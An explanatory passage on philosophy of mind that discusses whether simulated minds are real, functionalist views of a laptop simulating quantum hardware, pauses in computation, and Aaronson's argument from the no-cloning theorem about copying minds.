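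His comparison with the weather has a similar weakness. Chandaria and colleagues point out that although a simulated storm leaves everything dry, a simulated pocket calculator is still a calculator, since it gives you 4 when you enter 2 + 2. A simulation keeps the pattern of calculation but leaves out the material, so it can reproduce a calculator but not a storm. We can't decide which of these a mind resembles without already knowing whether computation is enough for a mind.

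The same question undermines a popular defence of simulated minds, which is that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth objects that this assumes the simulated person can feel at all.

Simulating quantum hardware raises another difficulty, even for functionalists. A good laptop can store all 2³⁰ amplitudes of a device with 30 entangled qubits in about 17 gigabytes and follow the device's quantum state very accurately. A pulse that rotates one qubit acts on one physical part of the device, but to simulate that rotation the laptop has to change about a billion numbers, a few at a time, in memory cells that are not entangled with one another. The laptop therefore reproduces the device's sequence of mathematical states through a very different pattern of causes among its physical parts.

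Functionalists can reasonably disagree about this laptop. If a mind depends only on the abstract sequence of states, and on how that sequence would have changed with different inputs, the simulation has what a mind requires. If a mind depends on how the physical parts affect one another, even a perfectly accurate simulation may lack it. A faster processor or more memory would not change the answer.

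Slowness seems less important. Campero and colleagues quote Shiller, who asks what would happen if someone paused a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. A functionalist would naturally answer that nothing is felt during the pause and that the experience then continues as if there had been none. An ordinary processor also spends part of every cycle waiting for the next tick, so anyone who objects that a machine whose clock ticks once a century is paused almost all the time would have to raise the same objection to fast digital machines.

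### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

Anyone can copy a digital program, and if the program has a mind when it runs, each running copy has one too. Scott Aaronson's 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* considers what would change if a mind depended on quantum states that nobody can copy.

The no-cloning theorem says that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose that a machine correctly copies a qubit in state |0⟩ onto a blank qubit, giving |00⟩, and one in state |1⟩, giving |11⟩. Quantum evolution treats each part of a superposition separately, so if the original is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the machine produces

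(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Two separate copies of the original would be in the state

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

The machine has entangled the two qubits instead of copying one. Measuring the original first doesn't help, because a measurement gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the information about the amplitudes. Engineers can prepare a known state as often as they like, and they can use quantum teleportation to move an unknown state from one place to another. But teleportation destroys the original, so there is never more than one copy of the state.

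Aaronson raises the possibility that brains might amplify tiny unknown quantum states into differences in behavior. If they do, a scanner could never record enough about a person to predict their choices or to build a copy certain to make the same ones. The idea would fail if a classical description of the brain, such as a record of its connections and chemical levels, captured everything relevant to thought. Rapid decoherence in neurons makes it more plausible that such a description would be enough, but doesn't guarantee it, because amplifying a quantum event does not require a long-lasting superposition.

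If a person's identity depended on the exact quantum state of the brain, the theorem would rule out surviving as a digital copy, because a scan would lose that state. Teleportation might in principle transfer it. A conscious quantum computer would be easier to duplicate. If its owners knew its starting state and program, they could prepare a second machine in the same way, and the two would remain alike until a measurement gave them different random results.

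None of this prevents different systems from having the same kind of mental state. Two people can both be in pain even though their brains are never in the same quantum state, and parents produce new minds without copying their own. If the role of pain included an exact quantum state, no two people would ever have the same kind of pain, and one person would hardly ever have it twice.
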